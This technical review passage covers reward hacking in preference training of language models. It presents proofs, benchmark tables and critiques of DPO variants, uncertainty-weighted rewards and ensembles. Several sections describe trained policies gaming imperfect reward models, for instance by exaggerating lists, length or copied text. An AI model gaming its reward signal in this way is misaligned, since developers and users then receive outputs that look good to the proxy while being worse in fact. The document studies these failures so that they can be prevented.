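### A poor response that wins by chance

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) proves that a single unlucky comparison can mislead most preference-training methods. It distinguishes Type I reward hacking, where a poor response that is rare in the data looks good by chance, from Type II, where a good but rare response looks bad by chance.

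The Type I example is a three-armed bandit, a toy problem with one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C. The policy's probability for each response is proportional to $e^{\theta}$, with a separate $\theta$ between 0 and 1 for each response. The true reward is 1 for A and 0 for B and C, and the reference model gives each response a probability of 1/3. Each of the $N$ recorded pairs compares A with C with probability $1/N$, and otherwise compares A with B.

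The probability that the dataset contains exactly one comparison between A and C is $(1-1/N)^{N-1}$, which is at least $1/e$, or about 0.37. C wins that comparison with probability 0.27. The chance that the only comparison involving C is misleading is therefore at least about 10%, however large the dataset is.

Even if an oracle gave DPO the best parameters for A and B, which are 1 and 0, DPO would still have to find $\theta_C$. Only one pair involves C, and its loss is

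$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\theta_C - 1)\big)$$

For every positive $\beta$, this loss falls as $\theta_C$ rises, so DPO sets $\theta_C$ to its maximum of 1 and the policy produces C as often as A. The table gives the resulting probabilities and the KL divergences calculated from them.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average true reward | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
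| Best possible policy | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.12 nats |
| DPO | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.08 nats |

DPO's policy is closer to the reference model than the best policy is. A KL limit strict enough to exclude DPO's policy would therefore exclude the best one too.

IPO and SimPO fail in the same way at every setting. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token. For χPO, Rashidinejad and Tian use a second version of the example, in which B is also worth 1 and the reference model is already the best possible policy. The misleading comparison raises C's probability from 16% to 33% whenever $\beta$ is at most 1/3. The average true reward falls from 0.84 to 0.67, at a divergence of only 0.10 nats.

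This result does not contradict χPO's guarantee, which assumes that the preference pairs come from the reference model. These examples break that assumption, because the reference model generates C fairly often but the data hardly contain it.

The examples also show a limit of weighting. Giving the misleading pair a small positive weight does not change the solution, because no other pair determines $\theta_C$. Deleting the pair works in the second version, where $\theta_C$ starts at 0 and would stay there. But in the first version $\theta_C$ starts at 1, so deleting the pair would not change how often the policy writes C.

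The proof applies to policies trained until the loss reaches its minimum. In the second version, stopping early would prevent most of the damage, because the misleading pair contributes only about $1/N$ of the gradient.

### A good response that loses by chance

In the Type II example, only C has a true reward of 1, and the reference model is again the best possible policy, generating C 58% of the time. There is at least a 10% chance that C appears in only one comparison and loses it. DPO then lowers $\theta_C$ from 1 to 0, so the policy generates each response a third of the time and the average true reward falls from 0.58 to 0.33. SimPO and, when $\beta$ is at most 1, χPO have the same result. IPO lowers the average true reward by at least 0.1 in the same range of $\beta$.

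Preference training has made a good model worse here. Ordinary pessimism would not prevent this, because a lower confidence bound lowers the scores of responses with little data, including the best one. It is safer to keep the reference model's preference until there is enough evidence to change it.

### Weighted entropy against poor responses

Rashidinejad and Tian propose a separate remedy for each failure. Against Type I they use POWER, which looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the data. The objective also includes a bonus for weighted entropy:

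$$H_w(\pi) = -\sum_y w(y)\,\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

With equal weights this is ordinary entropy, which is highest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. POWER sets $w(y)$ to 1 divided by the response's length, which discourages long responses. The resulting loss combines a preference loss with a fine-tuning term. The preference loss uses the average log-probability per token, with a small adjustment for length and no reference model. The fine-tuning term, with strength $\eta$, makes the chosen responses more likely. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that, as the data grow, POWER performs nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

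All responses in the toy examples have the same length, so the fine-tuning term must be what prevents the Type I failure. Its effect on $\theta_C$ is proportional to

$$(\text{share of chosen responses that are C}) - \pi(C)$$

The share is $1/N$, while the policy produces C at least 21% of the time, so the term lowers the probability of C. With 1,000 pairs, an $\eta$ of 0.005 is enough to recover the best policy.

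By the same formula, the term also pushes down any response that appears in no pair, because its share of the chosen responses is zero, so the term can act where there is no example to weight. But it does this to good responses as well as bad ones, and Rashidinejad and Tian prove that POWER still fails in the Type II example.

### Labels that move towards the policy

Their remedy for Type II, dynamic labels, keeps the policy near its initial preferences where data are thin. Let $n$ be the share of the dataset that compares two particular responses, and $\hat p$ the fraction of those comparisons that the more successful one won. If $d$ is the difference between their $\theta$ values, the policy's own preference is $\sigma(d)$. Ordinary training pulls $d$ with strength $n(\hat p - \sigma(d))$. Dynamic labels add a variable $l$, which starts at 1 and changes the pull to

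$$n\,\big((2\hat p - 1)\,l - \sigma(d) + 1 - \hat p\big)$$

At each step, $l$ moves a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards the value that would make this pull zero:

$$l \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,l + \gamma\,\bar l, \qquad \bar l = \frac{\sigma(d) - (1-\hat p)}{2\hat p - 1}$$

Well-covered pairs update the policy strongly, so it learns the preference before the label has moved far. When a pair is thinly covered, the label reaches $\bar l$ first, and the gradient vanishes before the policy's preference has changed much.

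The two equations can be combined. If $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $d_0$ the initial difference, $d$ changes at the rate

$$\alpha n\,\big(\hat p - \sigma(d)\big) - \gamma\,(d - d_0)$$

The first term pulls the policy towards the data with a strength that depends on coverage, while the second pulls it back towards the initial model regardless of coverage. If one response won 90% of the comparisons and the initial model had no preference, the policy's preference for that response settles at 0.51 when $\alpha n/\gamma$ is 0.1, 0.78 when it is 10, and 0.88 when it is 100. Rashidinejad and Tian state that the preference for a well-covered pair converges exponentially to the observed fraction. Under this equation, it stays slightly short of that fraction however long training lasts, though the gap shrinks as coverage grows.

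Conservative DPO uses fixed smoothing, so it gives a pair the same target margin whether one comparison supports it or a thousand do.

The theory relies on repeated comparisons of the same two responses, which preference datasets rarely contain. Rashidinejad and Tian therefore set $\hat p$ to 1 for the recorded winner in their experiments, which makes $\bar l$ the policy's current preference. Pairs that appear only once all have the same $n$, so the method can detect thin coverage only indirectly, through the effect of similar pairs on the policy. Without that effect, the labels move toward the policy's current preference. If that preference stays at 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.1, five updates lower a label from 1 to 0.80 and its pull on the policy from 0.50 to 0.30.

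### Results on Llama-3-8B

The full method, POWER-DL, combines both remedies. Rashidinejad and Tian tested it on Llama-3-8B models using two datasets, HelpSteer2 and the larger UltraFeedback. For each dataset, they trained one model on existing pairs of responses (about 7,000 for HelpSteer2 and 61,000 for UltraFeedback) and another on pairs that the starting model had written. The second model started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama, so its scores are higher throughout.

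GPT-4 judged the answers against those of another GPT-4 model. Each cell gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions. ROPO is a noise-tolerant method that adds a bounded term to the DPO loss.

| Method | HelpSteer2, existing pairs | HelpSteer2, own responses | UltraFeedback, existing pairs | UltraFeedback, own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
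| DPO | 18.5%, 10.0% | 40.9%, 29.6% | 22.5%, 13.3% | 44.2%, 38.4% |
| cDPO | 19.1%, 8.5% | 42.3%, 34.4% | 21.1%, 11.4% | 45.0%, 39.5% |
| ROPO | 21.2%, 9.5% | 41.0%, 31.5% | 22.9%, 10.9% | 45.6%, 33.7% |
| χPO | 11.1%, 5.1% | 42.1%, 35.8% | 13.2%, 8.9% | 44.3%, 34.7% |
| POWER | 29.6%, 19.0% | 43.5%, 31.5% | 23.7%, 16.0% | 46.9%, 38.0% |
| POWER-DL | 31.5%, 21.5% | 47.2%, 34.8% | 27.0%, 17.3% | 49.0%, 41.5% |

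POWER-DL beat DPO, cDPO and ROPO in every column. Adding dynamic labels to POWER raised scores by 2.0 to 3.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.3 to 3.5 on Arena-Hard. The largest gain, a 13-point lead over DPO in the first column, came mostly from POWER itself, which led by 11 points without the dynamic labels. Averaging over length may explain some of POWER's lead, because SimPO also does this and scored 25.4% in the same test.

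The χPO results are better evidence for the coverage argument. On existing pairs, χPO scored 7 to 9 points below DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but it matched or slightly beat DPO when the pairs came from the starting model. The theory predicts this pattern if distance from the reference model measures uncertainty well only when the reference model wrote the data. The starting models also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data's source. The gain from dynamic labels was no larger on existing pairs than on the model's own responses.

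These win rates don't measure reward hacking directly, because no experiment tracked a proxy reward against true quality. Rashidinejad and Tian also checked for damage to other abilities, such as arithmetic, and report gains of up to 7 points for POWER-DL. The largest gain comes from the model trained on existing UltraFeedback pairs. For that model, the published POWER-DL and ROPO scores are identical on all eight tests, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

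### A learned anchor for each prompt

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, compare each response with a learned reference point instead of with the other response. If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses and $a(x)$ is the anchor for the prompt, their method, UAPO, minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\big(\log\sigma(r_w - a(x)) + \log\sigma(a(x) - r_l)\big)$$

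A small linear layer learns the anchor during training. The loss treats the two responses separately, so it can also use unpaired responses.

They interpret the anchor as an uncertainty penalty that lowers the reward from $r$ to $r - a(x)$, as in pessimistic reinforcement learning. This is unconvincing, because the anchor depends on the prompt, not the response. Subtracting the same amount from every response's reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so the anchor cannot make the policy avoid a poorly covered response. They also give no bound on the true reward for a finite dataset.

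If the anchor can adapt freely to a single pair, the loss is lowest when the anchor is halfway between the two rewards. The loss then becomes $-2\log\sigma(m/2)$, which is DPO with half the $\beta$ and twice the weight. Any protection against doubtful labels must therefore come from prompts sharing the linear layer, or from several responses to each prompt.

The tests give mixed support. Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 40% of the training pairs and compared SimPO with SimUAPO, its anchored version. On AlpacaEval 2 with a Mistral model, the length-adjusted win rate fell by 9.0% for SimPO and 2.1% for SimUAPO, relative to training on the original labels. With Llama-3-8B, it fell by 6.4% for SimPO and 4.9% for SimUAPO. But the unadjusted win rate for Llama fell by only 2.9% for SimPO and by 12.2% for SimUAPO.

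In SimPO's own results, the Llama model's length-adjusted win rate was 26.0% before preference training, 50.1% after training on the original labels, and 46.9% after training with 40% of the labels swapped. The model therefore kept 87% of the improvement despite the noise, as it would if random errors largely cancelled out. By contrast, Luo and colleagues found that plain DPO lost much of its quality when they flipped 30% of the labels in a smaller dataset. The harm from random flips evidently depends on the amount of data and the training method.

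The anchor helped more clearly when each prompt came with one chosen and three rejected responses. With this larger dataset, SimUAPO's length-adjusted win rate for Llama rose from 51.2% to 55.2%, while SimPO's fell from 50.1% to 45.7%. The extra responses also widen the coverage of each prompt, so this gain could have occurred without correcting any wrong labels.

### Agreement between policies trained on separate data

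χPO needs to know which model wrote the training responses, and for many public datasets developers don't have access to those models. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, avoid this requirement by training several policies. Their method, PEPO, splits the preference pairs into $L$ separate subsets and trains a DPO-like policy on each. When PEPO generates text, the probability of a response is proportional to the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it, after an adjustment that puts the policies on the same scale.

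Suppose, without that adjustment, that two policies give three responses probabilities of (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and (0.60, 0.05, 0.35). The lower probabilities for each response are 0.60, 0.05 and 0.10, which become 0.80, 0.07 and 0.13 when scaled to add up to 1. PEPO can sample from this distribution without computing it for every possible response. It draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives that response, divided by the probability from the policy it was drawn from. Here it accepts 75% of draws, and it needs more draws when the policies disagree more.

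A single misleading comparison falls into only one subset, so it can make a poor response more likely under only one policy, and taking the minimum removes the effect. This does not help in the Type II case, where a good response loses one comparison by chance, which lowers its probability under one policy and therefore in the final distribution.

The guarantee uses a coverage coefficient. For a single prompt, if $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the training responses and $\pi^*$ is the policy used for comparison, the coefficient is

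$$C^* = \sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)}$$

Suppose the data contain three responses with frequencies of 4%, 93% and 3%. A policy that always outputs the second has a coefficient of 1.08, and one that always outputs the third has a coefficient of 33. Guarantees for DPO depend on the largest coefficient of any policy, which is 33 here. Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO's shortfall against a given policy shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, where $C^*$ is that policy's own coefficient. PEPO should therefore do nearly as well as a good policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover bad policies poorly.

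The proof applies only when there are finitely many prompts and responses and the policy can set each probability separately. The bound also grows with the number of possible responses, so it is far too loose to give useful numbers for language.

The experiments also differ from the theory in the correction they apply. In the proof, each policy treats $k$ wins in $n$ comparisons as $k$ wins in $n+2$, so one win in one comparison counts as one in three, and the correction is largest for pairs with few comparisons. The language-model experiments apply the same small correction to every pair. It lowers the pull at a margin of 0 only from 0.50 to 0.475, so nearly all the pessimism in these experiments comes from taking the minimum.

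Barla and colleagues tested PEPO on three responses with the frequencies above, the second of which was the best. When the reference model matched the data, both PEPO and χPO did better than DPO. They then used a reference model that wrote the third response 99.95% of the time. PEPO still found the best response, but χPO failed because it treated that response as uncertain, even though the data covered it well.

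They also trained language models on UltraFeedback and compared their answers with those of the starting models, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. DPO's win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's rose and then levelled off. PEPO used three policies for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. The DPO checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best one. At each method's best checkpoint, PEPO's win rate was 76.1% for Llama, compared with 70.7% for χPO, and 87.2% for Mistral, compared with 82.8%. These figures come from one training seed, and the best checkpoints were chosen using the benchmark itself, but the fact that PEPO's win rate did not later decline is more relevant to reward hacking than the peak scores.

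PEPO has practical drawbacks. Each policy is trained on only part of the data, so using too many policies made results worse. One evaluation took about 80 hours with exact sampling and 1.25 hours with an approximation that takes the minimum separately for each token. PEPO also does not produce a single trained model, so developers cannot use its output as the starting point for further training.

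Responses that appear in no pair remain a problem. The policies all start from the same reference model, so their estimates for such a response may agree without any evidence. The proof treats these estimates as arbitrary, and it is unclear why the lowest of several arbitrary estimates should be pessimistic. A developer has to deal with these responses by acting on what the policy writes, for example by penalising uncertain rewards on fresh samples or collecting new comparisons of those samples.

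## Whether confidence can be measured, and which examples it removes

Down-weighting pairs in a dataset works only as well as the estimate of their uncertainty. Developers usually take that estimate from repeated human votes, a reward model ensemble, a judge model's probabilities or the policy's own margin, and low confidence means something different for each source.

| Source | What low confidence reflects | Cost | Main weakness |
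|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among annotators | Ambiguity, differing tastes, slips | Several votes per pair | Shared bias looks like certainty |
| Reward model ensemble | Too little relevant data | Training and running several models | Members can share an error |
| Judge model's token probabilities | Ambiguity and ignorance, mixed | One or two extra model runs per pair | Often overconfident |
| Policy's own margin | Conflict between the label and earlier learning | Almost nothing | Protects errors already learned |

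### What each source measures

Annotators' votes are the most direct measure of ambiguity, but accuracy requires many votes. If 70% of readers would prefer one response in a pair, the share among four annotators has a standard error of 23 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take 84 votes per pair.

Even an accurate share does not show why people disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets that record individual judgements: MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 with three to five. Annotators clearly disagreed on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers classified the causes in small samples of these contested pairs, allowing several causes per pair. Length played a part in 38% and 44% of the sampled pairs respectively, formatting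 in 20% and 32%, and errors in the responses in only 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement came from taste or vague prompts, so treating contested pairs as mislabelled is wrong for most of them. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) points out that using agreement to measure an item's difficulty assumes that a single true label exists.

Ensembles have the opposite weakness, because all the members can give an ambiguous pair a probability of 0.5 and so show no disagreement. In tests reported in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, ensembles struggled to recognise ambiguity that the researchers had created by swapping labels. Ensembles can also show disagreement when their members make the same predictions. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on reward differences, so one member can score every response to a prompt 3 points higher than another without predicting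 different preferences. *RewardUQ* adds a training term that keeps rewards centred on zero, because such offsets would otherwise inflate the standard deviation across members.

A judge model's probability mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, because a judge may give 0.5 both to two evenly matched answers and to a pair it cannot assess.

Ono and colleagues get a confidence estimate from a single reward model. They calculate how far the weights in its last layer would have to move before a response's advantage changed sign:

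$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\|h - \bar h\|}$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, $h$ is the response's list of features, and $\bar h$ is the average list for all sampled responses to the prompt. With an advantage of 1, a response at distance 2 from the average has $\Delta = 0.5$ and one at distance 10 has $\Delta = 0.1$, so the second response's update depends more on the exact weights. The method needs neither extra reward models nor the reward model's training data, which developers often lack when they use someone else's model. Its weakness is that a badly overrated response has a large advantage, which makes $\Delta$ larger.

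### Calibration tests

A reward model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. The confidence factor $2p-1$ doubles any error in $p$. If the true probability is 0.55 and the model gives 0.65, the pair gets a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.1. An error of 0.1 therefore matters most for the doubtful pairs that weighting is meant to restrain.

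*RewardUQ* compared ensembles, a Bayesian last layer and repeated runs of one network with dropout. Their calibration error was mostly below 0.10 on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. No method was best throughout, and starting from a model already tuned for reward prediction mattered more than the choice of method. These figures are somewhat favourable because *RewardUQ* selected settings partly for low calibration error on other data. The error of each method's confidence bounds was mostly below 0.04, but this measure counts only bounds that exclude the true frequency, so an uninformative interval from 0 to 1 would score perfectly.

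*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a calibration error of 26.7% on RewardBench for a baseline Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Two reward models trained with the paper's methods had errors of 10.6% and 5.2%. Accuracy was 69.6% for the baseline and 81.0% and 90.9% for the two trained models, so here the more accurate models were also better calibrated.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, found a strong but imperfect link between accuracy and calibration on RewardBench 2, where a reward model picks the best of four responses. The link was weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. They suggest that one small slip can make such an answer wrong, so confidence tracks correctness less closely. Their calculation is in some doubt because the printed formula divides each reward by the sum of the four. For models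 trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, the formula should exponentiate the rewards first, because negative rewards would otherwise give meaningless probabilities.

Developers can also correct confidence afterwards. *WildReward* (2026) uses Platt scaling, which passes the score difference $s$ through $\sigma(as+b)$. The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ on half of a benchmark and measure calibration on the other half. This tests whether the correction works on similar pairs, but not whether it still works once a policy's outputs change.

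The same difficulty affects formal guarantees. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of a reward interval from errors on held-out examples. The guarantee requires the new response and the held-out examples to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Policy training breaks this condition once it changes what the policy writes.

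Confidence estimates can err mostly in one direction. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) examined process reward models, which estimate from a partial solution whether a language model will reach the right answer. Before correction, the reward models consistently overestimated success, and more so for weaker language models and harder problems.

A low average calibration error can also hide a group of confident mistakes. Suppose a reward model is 90% confident in every choice, and a fifth of the test pairs involve a bulleted list. The model is right on half of the pairs with lists and on all of the others. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so its calibration error is zero, even though it is 90% confident on pairs with lists and does no better than chance on them. A policy that learns to write lists will encounter this weakness on every prompt.

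### Errors that ensemble members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, first clearly demonstrated that a whole ensemble can be confidently wrong in this way. They pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Versions of the same size differed only in random seed, which also changed the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members share the same pretraining, which take less compute to train. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually consistent news summaries.

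The reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test pairs. On Reddit summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining ranked the same 16 responses, their top choices differed more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining agreed more often, and each scored the other's top choices too highly.

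Ensembles of reward models helped, especially when their members had different pretraining. With best-of-$n$ selection on Reddit summaries, the summary chosen by a varied ensemble beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. The judge was a larger T5 trained on the same preference data, so all three win rates may be too high. Judging the policies trained by reinforcement learning with a separate model, PaLM 2, revealed more reward hacking. Subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores from their mean usually did no better than using the mean alone.

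Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for patterns that the policies had exaggerated. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, so the labels did not favour lists overall. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. The same happened with three of the five members used alone. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. On news summaries, every member pushed the policy towards short texts with fewer numbers, which have fewer opportunities for error.

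A simple model shows why weighting doesn't remove such errors. Suppose member $k$ scores a response as

$$r_k = r + b + e_k$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $b$ is an error that all members share, and $e_k$ is the member's own error. If the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging five members reduces their contribution to about 0.22 but leaves $b$ untouched. The measured disagreement is about 0.5 whether $b$ is 0, 1 or 10. A penalty or weight based on disagreement therefore cannot respond to $b$ at all. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

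*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves this observation formally. As an ensemble grows, the optimal policy for its mean reward approaches the optimal policy for the members' expected reward. This is the best policy for the true reward if the members are right on average, but if they share a bias, a larger ensemble reproduces that bias more exactly. Under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, an error of $b$ in one response's reward multiplies its odds against a correctly scored response by $e^{b/\beta}$, which is about 148 for $b = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

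The theorem also shows that the expected gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of members. This rate is little help in choosing an ensemble's size, because the worst-case constant in the proof is about five billion for rewards between −1 and 1 at $\beta = 0.1$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles experimentally.

Annotator votes and judges' probabilities can fail as measures of confidence in the same way. If ten annotators all mistake confident wording for accuracy, their label is unanimous, and a judge with the same bias gives that label a high probability.

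### When the policy sets its own weights

A policy's margin costs nothing extra to compute, but using it as a measure of confidence creates a feedback loop. Suppose a developer weights each label by the probability that the policy itself gives it. If a share $q$ of the labels favour response A over B, and $m$ is A's margin, the average pull is

$$q\,\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m) - (1-q)\,\sigma(-m)\,\sigma(m) = (2q-1)\,\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$$

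For any $q$ above one half, this is positive at every margin. If 51% of the labels favoured A, DPO would stop at a margin of 0.04. Under self-weighting, the margin keeps growing slowly, because each step towards the majority lowers the weight of the minority labels, which would otherwise stop the growth.

With a steeper weight, such as $\sigma(2m)$, training can reinforce the policy's earlier mistakes even when most labels contradict them. The margin then rises only if it already exceeds $-\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is −1.39 when 80% of the labels favour A ($q = 0.8$). Suppose biased pairs elsewhere in the dataset have already pushed the margin to −2. The labels for A now pull with a total strength of 0.013 and those for B with 0.023, so the policy moves further towards B, which only 20% of the labels favour. Using an outside model with frozen scores, like the small annotator in CW-PO, avoids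 this problem because the policy's mistakes cannot change that model's confidence.

Training can also make the policy's confidence less reliable. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) discusses this as a consequence of reward hacking and proposes adding a calibration term to the reward. If $\hat p$ is the model's probability for the option it selects, the term is $-|\hat p - 1|$ when the option is correct and $-|\hat p - 0|$ when it is wrong. The paper acknowledges that the term requires known answers, which open-ended writing rarely has.

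The proposed term also rewards the overconfidence it should discourage. If the model is right 70% of the time, an accurate confidence of 0.7 earns −0.42 on average, while a confidence of 1 earns −0.30. Squaring the difference between confidence and correctness would fix this, because a confidence of 0.7 would then earn the highest average.

### Doubtful examples can be useful

Active learning uses the same uncertainty estimates for the opposite purpose, to find the examples a model would learn most from. Houliston and colleagues describe one such method, Active-DPO, which selects the pairs where the policy's predictions are most uncertain.

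Active learning has some statistical support. For pairs whose responses' features are equally far apart, the information a comparison provides about a Bradley–Terry reward model is proportional to $\sigma(d)\,\sigma(-d)$, where $d$ is the reward difference. This product is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and 0.018 at a difference of 4, about 14 times less. The confidence factor $2p-1$ instead rises from 0 to 0.96 between the same two pairs.

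The two approaches conflict less when the kind of uncertainty is known. If a reward model is unsure because it has seen few legal arguments, a careful label on a legal argument is valuable. If readers are evenly split, one more vote is little help in deciding which response to favour, although many votes would show that the two are equally good. Active learning is also a way to choose which pairs to label, whereas weighting adjusts how much an existing label counts. When the members of an ensemble disagree about a pair, the uncertainty estimate may therefore be better used to request a second label than to reduce the pair's weight.

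*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* observes that modest confidence can also mean that both answers are good. Ignoring such a pair does little harm when the policy only has to choose between the two. But a comparison can also be near 0.5 when both answers are dangerous. The comparison doesn't record that danger, so giving it a small weight discards no information about it. Separate ratings of each response, as in HelpSteer2, do record the danger.

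Experiments support both sides. In the tests by Afzali and colleagues described earlier, training on only the 30% of pairs with the most confident labels beat training on all of them. In the GDPO paper, switching to the new pairs, which had less confident labels, slightly raised GDPO's win rate on the helpfulness prompts but lowered DPO's. The new pairs also contained different responses, so confidence may not be the only cause. Still, the pattern suggests that uncertain pairs are useful when the loss accounts for their uncertainty but harmful when it treats their labels as certain.

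Weighting can also change the mix of subjects that a policy learns. If hard mathematics makes up 20% of a dataset and gets an average weight of 0.2, while everything else gets 0.8, the mathematics falls to about 6% of the total weight. A developer could restore the balance by scaling the weights within each subject, so that a doubtful proof loses weight only relative to other proofs.

### Disagreement between groups

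When people disagree because their values differ, how training treats contested pairs determines whose preferences the policy learns. Suppose eight of ten annotators prefer response A and two prefer B. The table shows where DPO would stop, as calculated from the loss, if it trained on this pair alone.

| Treatment | Margin in favour of A | Implied preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ten votes | 1.39 | 80% |
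| Keep all ten, each with weight 0.6 | 1.39 | 80% |
| Weight each vote by the share who agree with it | 2.77 | 94% |
| One majority label, weight 1 or 0.6 | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |
| Drop the pair | 0 | 50% |

Weighting the majority's votes more heavily, or discarding the minority's votes before training, distorts the balance between the groups, whereas giving every vote the same smaller weight preserves it. Most preference datasets contain one label per pair, so a weight of 0.6 only slows the policy's movement towards the majority. Dropping the pair is not neutral either, because the reference model then determines the choice.

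Keeping every vote does not guarantee that the minority gets what it wants. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 1.39 multiplies the reference model's odds of writing A rather than B by about a million. If the reference model wrote both equally often, the policy would almost never write B. At $\beta = 1$, it would write B a fifth of the time.

Across a whole dataset, the effect is less even-handed than the second row suggests. Suppose the two dissenters belong to a group that makes up 20% of annotators and votes together. Every pair that shows how the group's preferences differ then has a confidence factor of 0.6, while pairs on which everyone agrees have a factor of 1. Weighting therefore shifts influence away from the evidence of those differences.

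Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored one response above the other by about as much when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on every individual vote. When most annotators called a pair a tie, a leading open reward model with 27 billion parameters gave its higher-scored response an average probability of 0.76. Reward models that predict a distribution of scores were better at identifying contested pairs, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so its users could not have recovered them by reweighting.

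Several studies suggest that majority labels leave out some groups' views. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups considered some content unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites earlier work in which models of individual annotators recovered minority perspectives. According to a survey, *The Consensus Trap* (2026), majority voting typically favours a Western, white and male perspective. However, the majority view depends on who does the labelling. In the first study, women were among the groups whose views the majority labels represented best.

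*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) comes closest to measuring the effect on a trained model. It compares five ways of handling disagreement by how much each reduced toxicity relative to a control model. Keeping only ratings with full consensus, which in effect gives contested items a weight of zero, lowered the toxicity score by 0.039. Majority voting lowered it by 0.158, and keeping every rating was about 53% more effective than majority voting. Consensus filtering also leaves less training data, which may explain part of its poor result. The study did not measure how satisfied each group was with the answers. A direct test of confidence weighting would ask members of each group to rate policies trained with and without it, and no such study was found.

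Some researchers model the groups instead of weighting their disagreement. Jury learning, which *The Consensus Trap* describes, predicts how different annotators would judge an item and lets the developer choose the make-up of the panel. The safety study proposes adding minority groups' rules to a model of the majority's judgements. These rules can only make content count as more unsafe, so they help groups that find the majority too permissive but not those that find it too strict.

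## What weighting does to proxy reward and true quality in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the examples it learns from, so developers can weight responses that appear in no preference dataset as soon as the policy starts producing them. Researchers can also track the proxy and gold rewards together during training, which gives the most direct evidence on whether weighting prevents reward hacking.

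### The sign of the advantage

Ono and colleagues ran the most thorough of these tests, using a method they call sign-certified policy optimisation (SignCert-PO). They start from the sign of a response's advantage, which determines whether training makes the response more or less likely. If the reward model gets only the advantage's size wrong, the update is too large or too small, but if it gets the sign wrong, training reinforces a response it should discourage. Ono and colleagues assume that such sign errors often cause reward hacking.

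Their weight uses the distance $\Delta$ described earlier, which is how far the reward model's last-layer weights would have to move before the sign changed. If $v$ is the list of those weights, and $h$ and $\bar h$ are again the response's features and the group's average, the advantage is

$$A = v^\top (h - \bar h)$$

Moving $v$ by $\delta$ changes the advantage by $\delta^\top(h-\bar h)$. If the movement is no longer than $\epsilon$, this change is at most $\epsilon\,\|h-\bar h\|$. SignCert-PO assumes the worst case for each response, so it reduces the advantage's size by that amount:

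$$|A| - \epsilon\,\|h-\bar h\| = \Big(1-\frac{\epsilon}{\Delta}\Big)\,|A|, \qquad \Delta = \frac{|A|}{\|h-\bar h\|}$$

SignCert-PO therefore multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta$, which has the same effect as subtracting a penalty from its size. This moves both positive and negative advantages towards zero, whereas ordinary pessimism would lower an uncertain below-average score further.

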